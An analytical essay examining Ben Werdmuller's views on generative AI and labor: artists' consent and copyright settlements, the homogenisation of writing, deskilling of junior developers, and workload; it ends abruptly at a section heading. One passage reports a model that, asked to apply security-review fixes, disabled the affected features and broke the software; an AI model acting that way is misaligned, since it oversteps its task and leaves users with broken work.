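# Ben Werdmuller on generative AI's effects on labor and creative work

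## Who Ben Werdmuller is and how his view of AI changed

Ben Werdmuller is a technologist and blogger who writes about how software affects the people who use and make it. He has built social networks, invested in media startups and led technology at two American newsrooms, The 19th and ProPublica. Since 2023, much of his writing has been about generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or code on request using patterns learned from large amounts of existing work. He asks what happens to artists, writers, programmers and journalists when a machine can do part of their job. He uses the technology himself and recommends it for some purposes, but distrusts most of the companies that sell it. His estimate of what it can do changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that quotations from him are of little use without their dates.

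### Career and interests

Werdmuller began his career in 1995, building websites for local news, according to *About Ben Werdmuller*. He later co-founded Elgg, an open source social network that anyone could run on their own machines and modify. According to his ProPublica staff page, *Ben Werdmuller*, Oxfam and Greenpeace trained aid workers on Elgg, and several governments used it as an internal network. *Why incredible code isn’t enough* (Werdmuller and Kramer, 2026), an interview for the organisation New_ Public, compares him with Mark Zuckerberg, who was building Facebook at the same time. Werdmuller does not have Zuckerberg's private island, but he says he would rather not have built a platform that he considers culpable in facilitating a genocide.

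Sifa ID's career profile, *Ben Werdmuller*, gives the dates of his later jobs. In 2017 and 2018 he directed West Coast investments at Matter Ventures, which funded and coached young media companies, and he invested in 24 of them. He then spent a year as the first employee of Unlock, whose membership system for websites ran on the Ethereum blockchain. In March 2022 he became the first chief technology officer of The 19th, which covers gender, politics and policy. From May 2023 to July 2026 he worked for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, first as a consultant and then as senior director of technology. His duties included setting its AI strategy and developing AI-enhanced tools for its reporters.

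He is now a journalism fellow at Stanford. JSK Fellowships' *John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships names 60th class* lists him among 13 fellows for September 2026 to May 2027, each with a $130,000 stipend. The fellowship began on schedule. Sifa ID lists September as his starting month, and Kramer introduced him in October as a current fellow.

Werdmuller's career in open source and his board seat at A New Social, which works on the open social web, incline him against any technology that a few large companies control, but part of his job at ProPublica was to make AI useful. Around 2023, he commented briefly on Baldur Bjarnason's account of the financial damage of publishing a book critical of AI. Werdmuller wrote that his own critical pieces had lost him newsletter subscribers and that most of the lucrative job openings he saw involved AI, but he was not sure he regretted the criticism.

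### How he writes

Most of the posts on Werdmuller's index page, *AI*, are comments on other people's articles. He links to a piece, often uses a quotation from it as his headline, and adds up to a few hundred words. Between February and June 2026, he published dozens of these comments but only a handful of long essays.

The habit can mislead a hasty reader. The headline *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Werdmuller wrote the post to reject that claim. His considered opinions are easiest to find in three essays, from September 2023, summer 2025 and February 2026.

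He wrote the last two essays while he was ProPublica's head of technology, but not on its behalf, so they reflect his own views rather than ProPublica's decisions. In 2025 he said his advice was a personal mental model and not his employer's policy. In 2026 he declined to set out a full framework for managing AI coding because that was part of his day job.

### From autocomplete to "It works"

Werdmuller began *AI is not a paradigm shift. But it could be useful* (2023) with the collapse of NFTs, blockchain tokens that people bought to prove they owned the only "original" of a digital picture. By then, he wrote, 95% of them were worthless. He saw this as the usual course of a hype cycle, in which a breakthrough excites people, money pours in, the grand promises fail, interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and some modest use survives. He placed crypto in the trough and AI at the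 peak.

Werdmuller called generative AI "a really advanced version of auto-complete" and said that anyone who claimed otherwise was selling something. He thought its prose was bland and that it could not replace poets, artists or neurosurgeons, but he used it to find new angles on a piece of writing and to suggest ways of coding a function.

Werdmuller had worked in the crypto industry only a few years before, so the pattern understandably looked familiar. But his argument relied almost entirely on the comparison with crypto. The dot-com crash of 2000 fits the same curve as the NFT crash, and it left behind the modern web. So even if AI was at the top of a hype cycle, that didn't show how much of it would last. For that he needed an argument about the limits of the technology itself, and calling it "autocomplete" did little to supply one.

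By the summer of 2025, Werdmuller had proposed looking at AI technology separately from its vendors, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that sell access to AI models (*Evaluating AI*, 2025).

He asked what AI vendors want and how their services work. He argued that vendors want to become the dominant technology companies of a generation, which gives them a reason to build models for every possible market, gather as much data as they can, and embed their services in other businesses quickly. A customer's request normally goes to the vendor's servers, and the customer may not know whose servers those are. For example, a company that turns on Slack's AI features may be sending its data to OpenAI or Anthropic without having signed up with either. Running a model on one's own computer removes most of that privacy risk but doesn't fix any of the model's faults.

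When he discussed the technology, he mostly meant large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which their makers train chiefly to predict the next piece of text. He wrote that such a model is "not actually reasoning". It produces text that sounds like a plausible human response, so the text can sound completely confident even when it is wrong. For this reason, he regarded these errors as inherent in the technology. He advised starting with a human problem, considering AI as one possible tool among others, and judging products by what they can do today. He dismissed talk of superintelligence as marketing.

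His tone had changed since 2023. He now spoke of a major change in technology, and he regarded AI coding as less troubling than many other uses. The two lenses also made his position stronger, because a complaint about vendors' power does not depend on their products being bad and may even be more serious if the products are good.

Werdmuller had been a skeptic of AI coding, but in *Good vibes, bad vendors* (2026) he concluded, "It works." He recalled that six months earlier, LLMs had made inefficient choices and invented software libraries that did not exist. With the models of February 2026, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code (an LLM-based tool that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps) could investigate a problem, draw up a plan and carry it out. He also described engineering teams as "undergoing a paradigm shift", a phrase he had rejected for AI in the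 title of a 2023 piece.

This was a practitioner's judgement, based on his own experiments and conversations with peers, and he offered no measurements of how well the tools performed. It still carries some weight because he was giving up a position he had held in public. He did not change his view of the vendors. He thought the 2025 guide still held, and he now also worried that AI companies were selling below cost and might not survive. He also mentioned research suggesting that progress in LLMs was "already past the peak", a view that did not last the year.

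### The 2023 forecast, three years on

In September 2023 Werdmuller also predicted that within "a few years" people would realise that AI was not a step in the evolution of consciousness, and a crash would follow. AI companies would lose value, some would close, and another new technology would take AI's place. AI's real uses would then emerge, and it would become "mainstream, but not dominant". He thought this "a pretty safe bet" and told readers to "call me on it" if AI kept growing without a slump.

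Werdmuller can be challenged on AI's use and ability. More than a billion people use AI, and no other technology has replaced it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones, so text that merely sounds like mathematics fails.

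"Autocomplete" may still be a fair description of how LLMs learn, but it was a poor guide to what they would be able to do. The 2025 remark about reasoning has the same weakness, because knowing that a model learned by predicting words doesn't tell us what it had to learn to predict them well. To be fair to Werdmuller, the porridge was real in 2023, but he was wrong to assume that the technology could do no better than that year's products.

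The forecast could still prove right about money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report. That same week the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, as Croucher reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026). In *The AI Bubble* (2026), the economist Dean Baker welcomed the fall as the deflation of a bubble and argued that a later burst would have hurt more.

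Share prices have been volatile since. AI stocks had recovered some ground by 27 November, although the Nasdaq was on course for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). AI stocks fell again on 4 December. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reportedly stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Even so, the Nasdaq closed that day within 60 points of its level a week earlier. Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above their offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

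A real crash could still come. The European Central Bank, which Croucher cites, found that most of the big American cloud companies now spend more on AI than the cash they generate from their operations, and increasingly borrow to cover the difference. It warned that such a boom can end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy, but acknowledged that these companies' earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations. Croucher compares this to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Many network builders went bankrupt, but their networks stayed in use and demand eventually caught up.

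If AI goes the same way, Werdmuller will have been right that valuations would fall and companies would fail, but wrong about why. He expected people to discover that the technology was overrated, whereas investors in November were worried about borrowing costs, Anthropic's price and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's flat revenue, which followed a muted response to its latest model, is closer to the disappointment he had in mind. But OpenAI is only one company, and its revenue is still $50 billion a year.

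### The doubts that remain

Werdmuller is still not an AI enthusiast. In a post on 20 November 2026, he answered Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had told an interviewer that practically everyone on Earth would very likely become unemployable. Werdmuller wrote that AI would be transformative in the way that spreadsheets were, changing some jobs, removing others and creating new ones, but that it could not write "a poem that speaks to the heart". He said that there was very little evidence of a general collapse in employment and that superintelligence had not appeared. He also argued that predictions like Lin's, coming days before Anthropic's flotation, helped to make the company's product look powerful.

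His point about employment is his best supported. American unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to Xinhua, though an economist at ING Bank attributed the drop more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs. No collapse has happened yet, but Lin was talking about the future.

The claim about poems is weaker. Werdmuller names no test that a poem could pass or fail, and in May 2026 he had linked to a report that AI had apparently written a prize-winning short story, and had asked how the judges chose it. A commercial motive also does not make a prediction false. His rule of judging AI by what it can do today is useful for somebody deciding what to buy, but not for predicting what the next models will do. He wrote in February that any account of AI's abilities would probably be out of date within two or three months, yet in November he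 again relied on its present abilities when he predicted that it would not defeat anyone "any time soon".

He also replied that AI does not have to be better than a worker to take the worker's job. It has to be "good enough, and cheap enough" that someone finds the replacement profitable, and that is a human decision. His example was the newspaper company McClatchy. This part of his reply does not depend on any prediction, and it separates three questions that people often conflate when they argue about AI and work: whether AI can do the task, whether employers will use it to replace people, and whether they should.

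Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't mean answering yes to the others. Employers may replace staff with a tool that does the job badly, because they overrate it or because bad work is cheap enough. They may also keep everyone on but leave them worse off. The first outcome is displacement, the loss of jobs or commissions because a machine now does the work. The second is devaluation, a fall in the pay, standing or bargaining power of work that people still do, which the threat of replacement alone can cause. Devaluation could be entirely absent from unemployment figures, though a large displacement would show up in them.

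Werdmuller's view has changed least on whether employers *should* replace people with AI, but the basis for it has shifted. In 2025 he argued that AI should never replace a human employee because models make things up and carry biases. In February 2026 he accepted that AI could write working code, but still held that it could not and should not replace engineers. As the tools improve, unreliability becomes a weaker reason for that conclusion, and his case depends more on who holds the skills, who holds the power, and who is accountable for the result.

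## Artists and writers: consent, originality and solidarity

Werdmuller wrote most of his case against generated art in 2023 and 2024, when the tools were far weaker than they are now. He argued that AI companies took the work their models learned from, that the models' output would always be average, and that creative workers should refuse to use that output against one another. Of these three arguments, only the one about quality depends on how good the models are.

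### Consent

Werdmuller (2024), in *On being human and "creative"*, recommended an essay by Heather Bryant. Bryant wrote that generative AI would not exist without millions of pieces of other people's work, which its makers took without permission or payment because asking everyone would have been impractical and unaffordable. Werdmuller agreed, and called generative AI a theft of the effort and lived experience that go into art. A year later, in *Evaluating AI*, he added that models had been trained on pirated books and that independent blogs had become "fodder" for them.

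The argument is that generative AI needs an enormous amount of human work to learn from, that its makers took this work without asking or paying, and that they sell a product that depends on it and competes with the people who made it. On this view, anyone who profits from other people's work in that way owes them a say and a share of the money.

The usual objection is that learning from a book isn't taking it, and that a novelist who has read a thousand novels owes their authors only the price of the books. Judge William Alsup accepted something close to this in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors. He held that training Claude on books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission, because the training transformed the originals. He treated downloading and keeping pirated copies as a separate act that did infringe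 copyright. Alsup also approved Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). On that reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a book can train on it even if the author objects.

Werdmuller's side can answer that a human reader writes a few books in a lifetime, while a model can write for every publisher at once. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but it has little to do with consent. A copywriter whose work was never used to train a model can lose clients to ChatGPT as easily as one whose work was. Consent would protect jobs only if enough creators could withhold their work, or charge so much for it that AI stopped being cheap. Werdmuller came close to this view in November 2023, when he wrote that "AI itself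 is not the threat" and that the danger lay in its use for profit. The consent argument therefore supports paying creators for work already taken, but does much less to protect anyone's future income.

American courts have not decided whether AI training is fair use in general, Williams (2026) reported on 5 November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that Alsup's ruling and the *Kadrey v. Meta* ruling from the same month each depended on the facts of the case. In May of the same year, the US Copyright Office had similarly said that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

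On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' editorial work. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, argues that the ruling should worry companies sued over generative AI, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But a chatbot that writes new text for every purpose is a different case, because Ross's tool found relevant passages in court opinions for lawyers, and Thomson Reuters sells legal research too. A group of suits against OpenAI may bring a clearer answer. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association CCIA, defends training as fair use and calls those suits the most important opportunity yet to resolve the matter.

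### Who the Anthropic settlement paid

Werdmuller predicted in 2025 that lawsuits would do little for independent artists. He argued that large publishers and authors with representation could afford to sue, so the money would go to people who already had power and a platform. The *Bartz* case, which was still open at the time, has since led to a $1.5 billion settlement, the largest known copyright recovery. A judge approved it on 20 July 2026.

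According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries, it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and it was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. The final list had 482,460 books, and rightsholders claimed 91% of them. Each claimed book earns about $3,100, of which $2,203.56 was due in the week of 23 November.

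Anthropic had pirated about seven million works, and roughly 93% of them earned nothing from the copyright settlement. Most of the unpaid works were foreign or had no American copyright registration, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

Publishers did well from the settlement. By default, the publisher of a trade book still under contract takes half of the payment. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the settlement list, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimated that they were worth $21 million to the company, while the author of a single title would get about $1,500. One writer complained that a publisher had lost the payout on three of the writer's books by failing to register them, and would still take half on the two it did register. Macmillan has offered to compensate authors for its own failures to register.

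All of this fits Werdmuller's prediction, but the settlement also helped some people he expected it to miss. Self-published authors who had registered their books keep the full $3,100, twice what a Bloomsbury author gets. They didn't need to hire lawyers either, because three authors sued on behalf of the whole class and the lawyers' $101.5 million came out of the fund. Whether authors were paid depended mainly on whether their books were registered. Books with an attentive publisher were probably more likely to be registered, so Werdmuller was broadly right but too pessimistic about independent authors who had registered theirs.

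Werdmuller was right about illustrators and bloggers, since the Anthropic settlement covers only books. Several publishers and the novelist Scott Turow have since sued Meta, and their suit might cover even fewer works. Its proposed class would exclude any book without an ISBN, and many self-published ebooks have none, as Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* points out.

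The sum is also small compared with what Anthropic gained, at less than a thousandth of the company's market value on its first day of trading. It compensates rightsholders only for piracy, so it gives authors no say over training on books that a company has bought.

### Originality

Werdmuller (2023), in *We need solidarity across creative industries*, wrote that AI could never make the art he values most, which is subversive and provocative. Because of its technical limits, he wrote, "It'll always be, in the most literal sense, average." His reasoning seems to be that a model learns patterns from existing work and produces what those patterns make likely, so its output is near the average, while important art is not.

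"Average" can mean at least three things here, and the argument uses the word without distinguishing them. As a statistical description, it is wrong. At each step, an LLM calculates the probability of every possible next piece of text and picks one, usually with some randomness, rather than blending its sources into a mean. It can therefore produce a line that nobody has written before. The request also changes the probabilities, so if a user asks for a furious plumber's sonnet about a blocked drain, the likely continuation is very different from a typical sonnet.

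"Average" might instead mean a typical style, the sameness that many readers notice in AI prose. There is good evidence for this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly barred 45 from using an LLM and let the other 55 use one as they liked. About half of those 55 made little or no use of it, and their essays resembled those of the barred group. The rest had it write much of the text, and their essays were similar to one another. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the barred group. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

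The participants chose how much to use the model, though, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. A further experiment avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after comments from an expert, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and moved the essays in the same direction.

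A model could change a writer's argument even when asked to correct the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared human and AI-written reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference. The AI reviews scored papers a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance.

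Werdmuller shared the study in a March 2026 Werd I/O post, *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*. He said writers could ask a model for feedback but should never let it polish their prose, and the results for light users support this advice. He was wrong, though, that LLMs make writing less emotional. The models in the experiment added both positive and negative emotional words while cutting pronouns and personal experience.

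The effect of AI rewriting on meaning is less certain than its effect on style. In August 2026 Zhivar Sourati and colleagues published an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises. When they had older models rewrite human texts, variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21–50%, but in 87% of cases the meaning scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Such a score can stay high when a small change reverses a conclusion, as in the student's essay, but it suggests that these reversals don't usually happen. Both teams found that the writing became more alike.

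Neither study measures how good AI writing can get, so neither supports Werdmuller's point if "average" means a ceiling on quality. A model that could only repeat the middle of its training data would not have proved VP ≠ VNP. A program can check a proof, but nothing can check whether a poem is subversive. That makes original art harder to train for than mathematics, but not impossible.

### The prize story

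In May 2026 Jamir Nazir of Trinidad won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers soon accused him of using AI. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter *The Ruffian*, pointed to metaphors that made no sense and a fondness for "not x, but y" sentences, but acknowledged that nobody knew for certain.

The title of Werdmuller's *Like sunrise over a sink* (2026) is a simile from a competition story that he thought looked AI-generated, though he warned that "a false positive would be harmful." He also wondered whether the competition's organisers had used AI to sift the entries, since research on hiring had found that models favour CVs written by AI.

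The organisers deny this. People read the entries at every stage, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize*. The foundation spent a month reviewing how each winning author had worked, and upheld the judges' decisions. It has delayed the 2027 prize to review its rules. According to the foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*, Nazir is now the overall winner, ahead of 7,805 other entrants, and says the story grew out of childhood walks to school past rum shops.

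The case is awkward for Werdmuller's claim whoever wrote the story. If AI wrote it, experienced judges preferred generated fiction to thousands of human stories, and the chair called it "original, poetic and deeply moving". If Werdmuller answered that prize juries have conventional taste, he would need another way to recognise the art that AI supposedly can't make. If Nazir wrote it, as the review concluded, a human writer can sound enough like a machine to fool careful readers, and Werdmuller's caution about false accusations was the best part of his post.

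### Why average work can still cost people their jobs

Suppose a shop needs 200 product descriptions. A copywriter charges $30 each, or $6,000. A model writes them for a few dollars, and an employee spends an afternoon checking them. The copywriter's versions may well be better, but the shop has no reason to buy them unless they bring in nearly $6,000 more in profit. So even if AI never writes a great poem, it can take the ordinary commissions that many poets and novelists live on.

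The journalist Brian Merchant has collected accounts from 12 copywriters with similar experiences. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes one of them in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*. This writer had gone from feeling valued to editing "AI drafts of copy at a steep discount", because clients considered most of the work already done. The writer still had work, so this is devaluation rather than displacement.

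Merchant's series is called *AI Killed My Job*, so a copywriter whose business is thriving has little reason to write in. The twelve accounts can't show how common the experience is, or how much of the loss came from AI rather than from clients cutting their budgets for other reasons. They are better evidence of how the damage happens, since the writers know what their clients told them and what they now earn.

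### Solidarity

In November 2023, Werdmuller endorsed a rule from a post Tracy Durnell had written two days earlier, that people who would be uncomfortable if generated work replaced their own should not use generated work from other creative fields. He "strongly" believed in this, and added that all artists are valuable and that AI products "punch down" on people who already struggle to make a living.

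A novelist publishing her own book might need a cover. An illustrator would charge $800, and an image generator would cost almost nothing. She would be furious if a publisher replaced her with a model. But she would use the generator because it is cheap, the result looks fine and few readers will care, and the publisher could give the same reasons for replacing her. Unless she can find a relevant difference between covers and novels, she is asking illustrators for loyalty she doesn't show them.

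If she doesn't have $800, her best defence is that she was never going to commission anyone, so no illustrator loses a fee. She has no such excuse if she does have the money, and Durnell's rule makes no allowance for this real difference. But even without the money, she could use a cover with only lettering, or license a photograph and pay the photographer a little.

The rule also depends on goodwill, because a personal principle can't bind everyone at once as a union contract can. The novelist who follows it pays the full $800 herself, while any benefit is spread across thousands of artists, and she can't make them return the favour. It is also unclear whether code counts as creative work, which is awkward for Werdmuller, who uses coding tools trained on other people's work.

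Solidarity can be at issue even when artists have consented. In *AI data training companies like Scale AI are hiring poets* (September 2023), Werdmuller wrote that companies were hiring poets "to eliminate the possibility of being paid for their own work". The poets had agreed to the job and were paid for it, so nobody had stolen from them. If they did anything wrong, it was to other poets, whose work the models might replace. But a poet who turns the job down probably leaves it to the next applicant. "Eliminate" was also too strong, since very few poets made a living from their poems anyway.

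In March 2024 Werdmuller advised creators that if AI makes middle-of-the-road work easy to produce, they should make work that is "out there on the edges", where he thought algorithms could never go. He wished more people would do this anyway. This is good advice for an artist with another source of income, but much less useful to Merchant's copywriters, because a supermarket doesn't want subversive product descriptions. If a strange new style does find an audience, AI companies can train their next models on it without paying whoever invented it.

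## Software developers: how the work changes and who receives the gains

Werdmuller asked creative workers to refuse AI-generated work that replaces other people's work. He recommends AI tools in his own trade, software development, but worries about what they will do to the people who use them. He wrote *Good vibes, bad vendors* in February 2026 for people who run technology in newsrooms, non-profits and other organizations with few engineers and little money.

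### Deciding what to build

Werdmuller concluded that coding agents worked, but that people would still have to find out what users need, decide which problem is worth solving, and choose a design that will stay fast, secure and easy to change. Because agents speed up the coding but don't make those decisions, good judgement becomes the scarce skill. He expected senior engineers to become more valuable because they already spend much of their time on such decisions and write better instructions for agents.

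If a local newsroom wanted a page where tenants could report their rents, an agent could build the form in minutes. A senior engineer would ask how long the newsroom should keep tenants' addresses, what happens if landlords flood the page with false reports, and who will maintain it when the reporter leaves.

Other experienced programmers agree. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) described agents as amplifiers of experience and said he still relied on his 25 years as an engineer. Laurie Voss, whom Willison quoted in September, expected the cost of reviewing and fixing code to collapse too, so that finding out what people want and defining it precisely would become "the whole job". Experienced programmers have an interest in believing that their experience will keep its value, but they are also best placed to notice an agent's mistakes.

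Werdmuller predicted a split between outcome-driven developers, who want to put software in front of users quickly, and process-driven developers, who find meaning in the engineering itself. He counts himself among the outcome-driven and called the change "a giant relief". *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* (Brennan, 2026) gives the process-driven view. Brennan accepts that coding agents are good, but he doesn't have fun using them because he values the task they automate.

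The same split complicates a popular contrast between artists and engineers. In *What do coders do after AI?*, the technologist Anil Dash argues that LLMs take the "soulful" parts of creative work and leave the drudgery, but do the reverse in coding (Dash, 2026). For Brennan, coding was the soulful part. Werdmuller had mentioned a similar contrast in February, but thought that coding and the higher-level work were inseparable. Engineers solve problems better when they understand how the solution works, and write better code when they know who it is for.

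That is hard to reconcile with Werdmuller's relief. If coding and judgement are inseparable, an engineer who stops coding should slowly lose judgement too. If they can be separated, beginners might learn judgement without much coding. His best answer is probably that he has been building software since 1995 and can draw on that experience for years, which a beginner can't do.

### How beginners learn

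Werdmuller wrote that "friction is training": a junior engineer who takes a website down and spends the night finding out why will be more careful next time. Agents now do much of the debugging and reorganising of code, and they hide many of the failures. He asked who would be able to direct the agents once today's senior engineers had gone.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) supports Werdmuller's account of the mechanism. It argues that a developer who can't read and debug code can't specify precisely what an agent should build, or spot subtle defects in the result. It adds that the damage shows up late, because nobody would expect a junior whose learning suffered in 2025 to do senior-level design until 2030–2035.

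Employers have little reason to prevent this on their own. A company that trains a junior developer pays for the training, but a competitor may later hire that developer. Juniors used to offset part of that cost by doing simple work, which an agent can now do for less.

An agent makes choices that its instructions left open, and somebody has to judge them. Programmers rarely need to check what a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, produces, because it follows fixed rules. This difference weakens the objection that programmers have always handed work to their tools, and that software is doing fine even though few of them can write machine code today.

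This difference shrinks as agents improve. Willison no longer reads every line they write, even for software other people rely on, though he feels guilty about it. Werdmuller's rule is stricter. A human owner should take responsibility for every piece of generated code, and a second engineer should review it. If agents became so reliable that nobody needed to check them, the loss of checking skills would do little harm to software, but it would still weaken engineers' bargaining position.

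Werdmuller cites no comparison of juniors who learned with and without agents. He also suggests that agents could help engineers learn some skills faster by forcing them to think about users and design from the start. So de-skilling is a plausible prediction, and a company can try to prevent it by giving juniors code to own and time to understand it.

### The employment of young developers

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

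The 19% is the gap between the more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these jobs that disappeared. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that young people's employment fell 11% in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and rose 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. The figure also covers many jobs besides software. By September 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak.

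American developer employment has reached record levels after three years of AI use, according to *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026). People trying to enter the profession, however, are having trouble.

AI may not be the main reason entry-level hiring fell. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses another explanation, which is that workers age out of the youngest group during a hiring freeze. If a company stops hiring and fires nobody, its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no one replaces them, so its youngest group shrinks and its older groups grow, whatever caused the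 freeze. Comparing these jobs with ones less exposed to AI helps rule out an economy-wide freeze, but a freeze mainly in technology could still look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern weakens when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that their findings are descriptive rather than causal. An opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, cites a 2025 study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. The study found a similar decline in early-career employment but concluded that firms' adoption of AI had not driven it.

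Until February 2026, Werdmuller thought coding tools were unreliable, but most of the fall in young developers' employment came earlier. If AI caused the fall, either weaker tools were already good enough for junior work or employers were acting on what they expected AI to do. The payroll data cover only four months after he changed his mind, so they provide little evidence about the agents that convinced him.

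Young developers disagree about the cause. One interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said it was harder to get in "because AI builds the code that juniors used to write", while others simply described a tight job market. AI is probably one cause, as Brynjolfsson told OPB, but nobody has established how much it contributes.

Big technology companies in South Korea used to recruit new engineers in yearly groups. The leading ones have stopped open junior recruitment, and entry-level jobs made up only 4.4% of IT postings, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). With fewer juniors being trained, the country will have fewer experienced engineers in ten years, whether or not AI caused the drop in hiring.

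### Software by people who can't code

Some managers hope that agents will replace engineers entirely. In February, Werdmuller accepted that a product manager or journalist could use an agent to try out an idea, but said such prototypes "are not enduring software". In June, he wrote in *The community-first software era* that any organisation planning to "vibe code" its own tools, by asking an AI for software without engineers to judge it, was "in for a world of hurt". He compared the likely result to the Microsoft Access databases that spread through companies twenty years ago, which nobody knew how to maintain.

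Agents get many simple jobs right. Willison wrote in May that Claude Code kept producing straightforward components correctly, along with tests and documentation. But he also found that he could no longer judge a project by looking at it, even one of his own, because an agent can produce a polished description and comprehensive tests in half an hour. Judging a project is even harder for someone who can't read code.

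Some failures are easy to spot. Willison quoted a team that had asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, after which everything stopped working because the model had turned off the insecure features. A non-engineer would notice that, but might not notice a form that exposed readers' addresses.

Werdmuller is still right about software that has to last and that other people depend on. But plenty of useful software doesn't have to last. If a reporter needs a script to sort one batch of council records, it doesn't matter that the script would be horrible to maintain. Willison's test is who a bug would hurt, and he is happy for people to vibe code tools that only they will use. That seems a better test than whether the author is an engineer.

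### Heavier workloads

Werdmuller doubted that the gains from agents were as strong as their apparent magic suggested, and cited a Harvard Business Review article about a study by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan at UC Berkeley. Ye described the study in an interview with Laura Counts of the university's business school. Over eight months, Ye regularly observed work at a 200-person American technology company and conducted more than 40 interviews across its departments. Employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done, sent prompts at lunch and in the evening, and kept several jobs running at once, often without being asked. They described moments of momentum, but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

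The study covers one company and includes employees who aren't engineers, though Werdmuller's summary might suggest it covers only engineers. It doesn't support his doubt about the size of the gains, because these employees were doing more and interviews can't measure how much more the company produced. It is better evidence for his other worry, that workers may give up their evenings to produce more.

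In a later survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, 14% of those who used AI reported "brain fry", or mental fatigue from using or overseeing too much of it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The figure was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, ITPro reported. People said they were more productive with up to three AI tools, but much less so with four or more, according to Fortune (2026).

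In his March post on the survey, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Werdmuller concluded that AI was riskier for work that needs a lot of oversight, such as coding, and safer for routine tasks. The researchers made a more careful claim, that workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. This may be bad for senior engineers, because an agent that leaves them only the hard decisions takes away the easy work in between. But the survey can't show whether the tools exhausted people or people with exhausting jobs used more tools, and most software engineers didn't report the problem.

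### Who keeps the money

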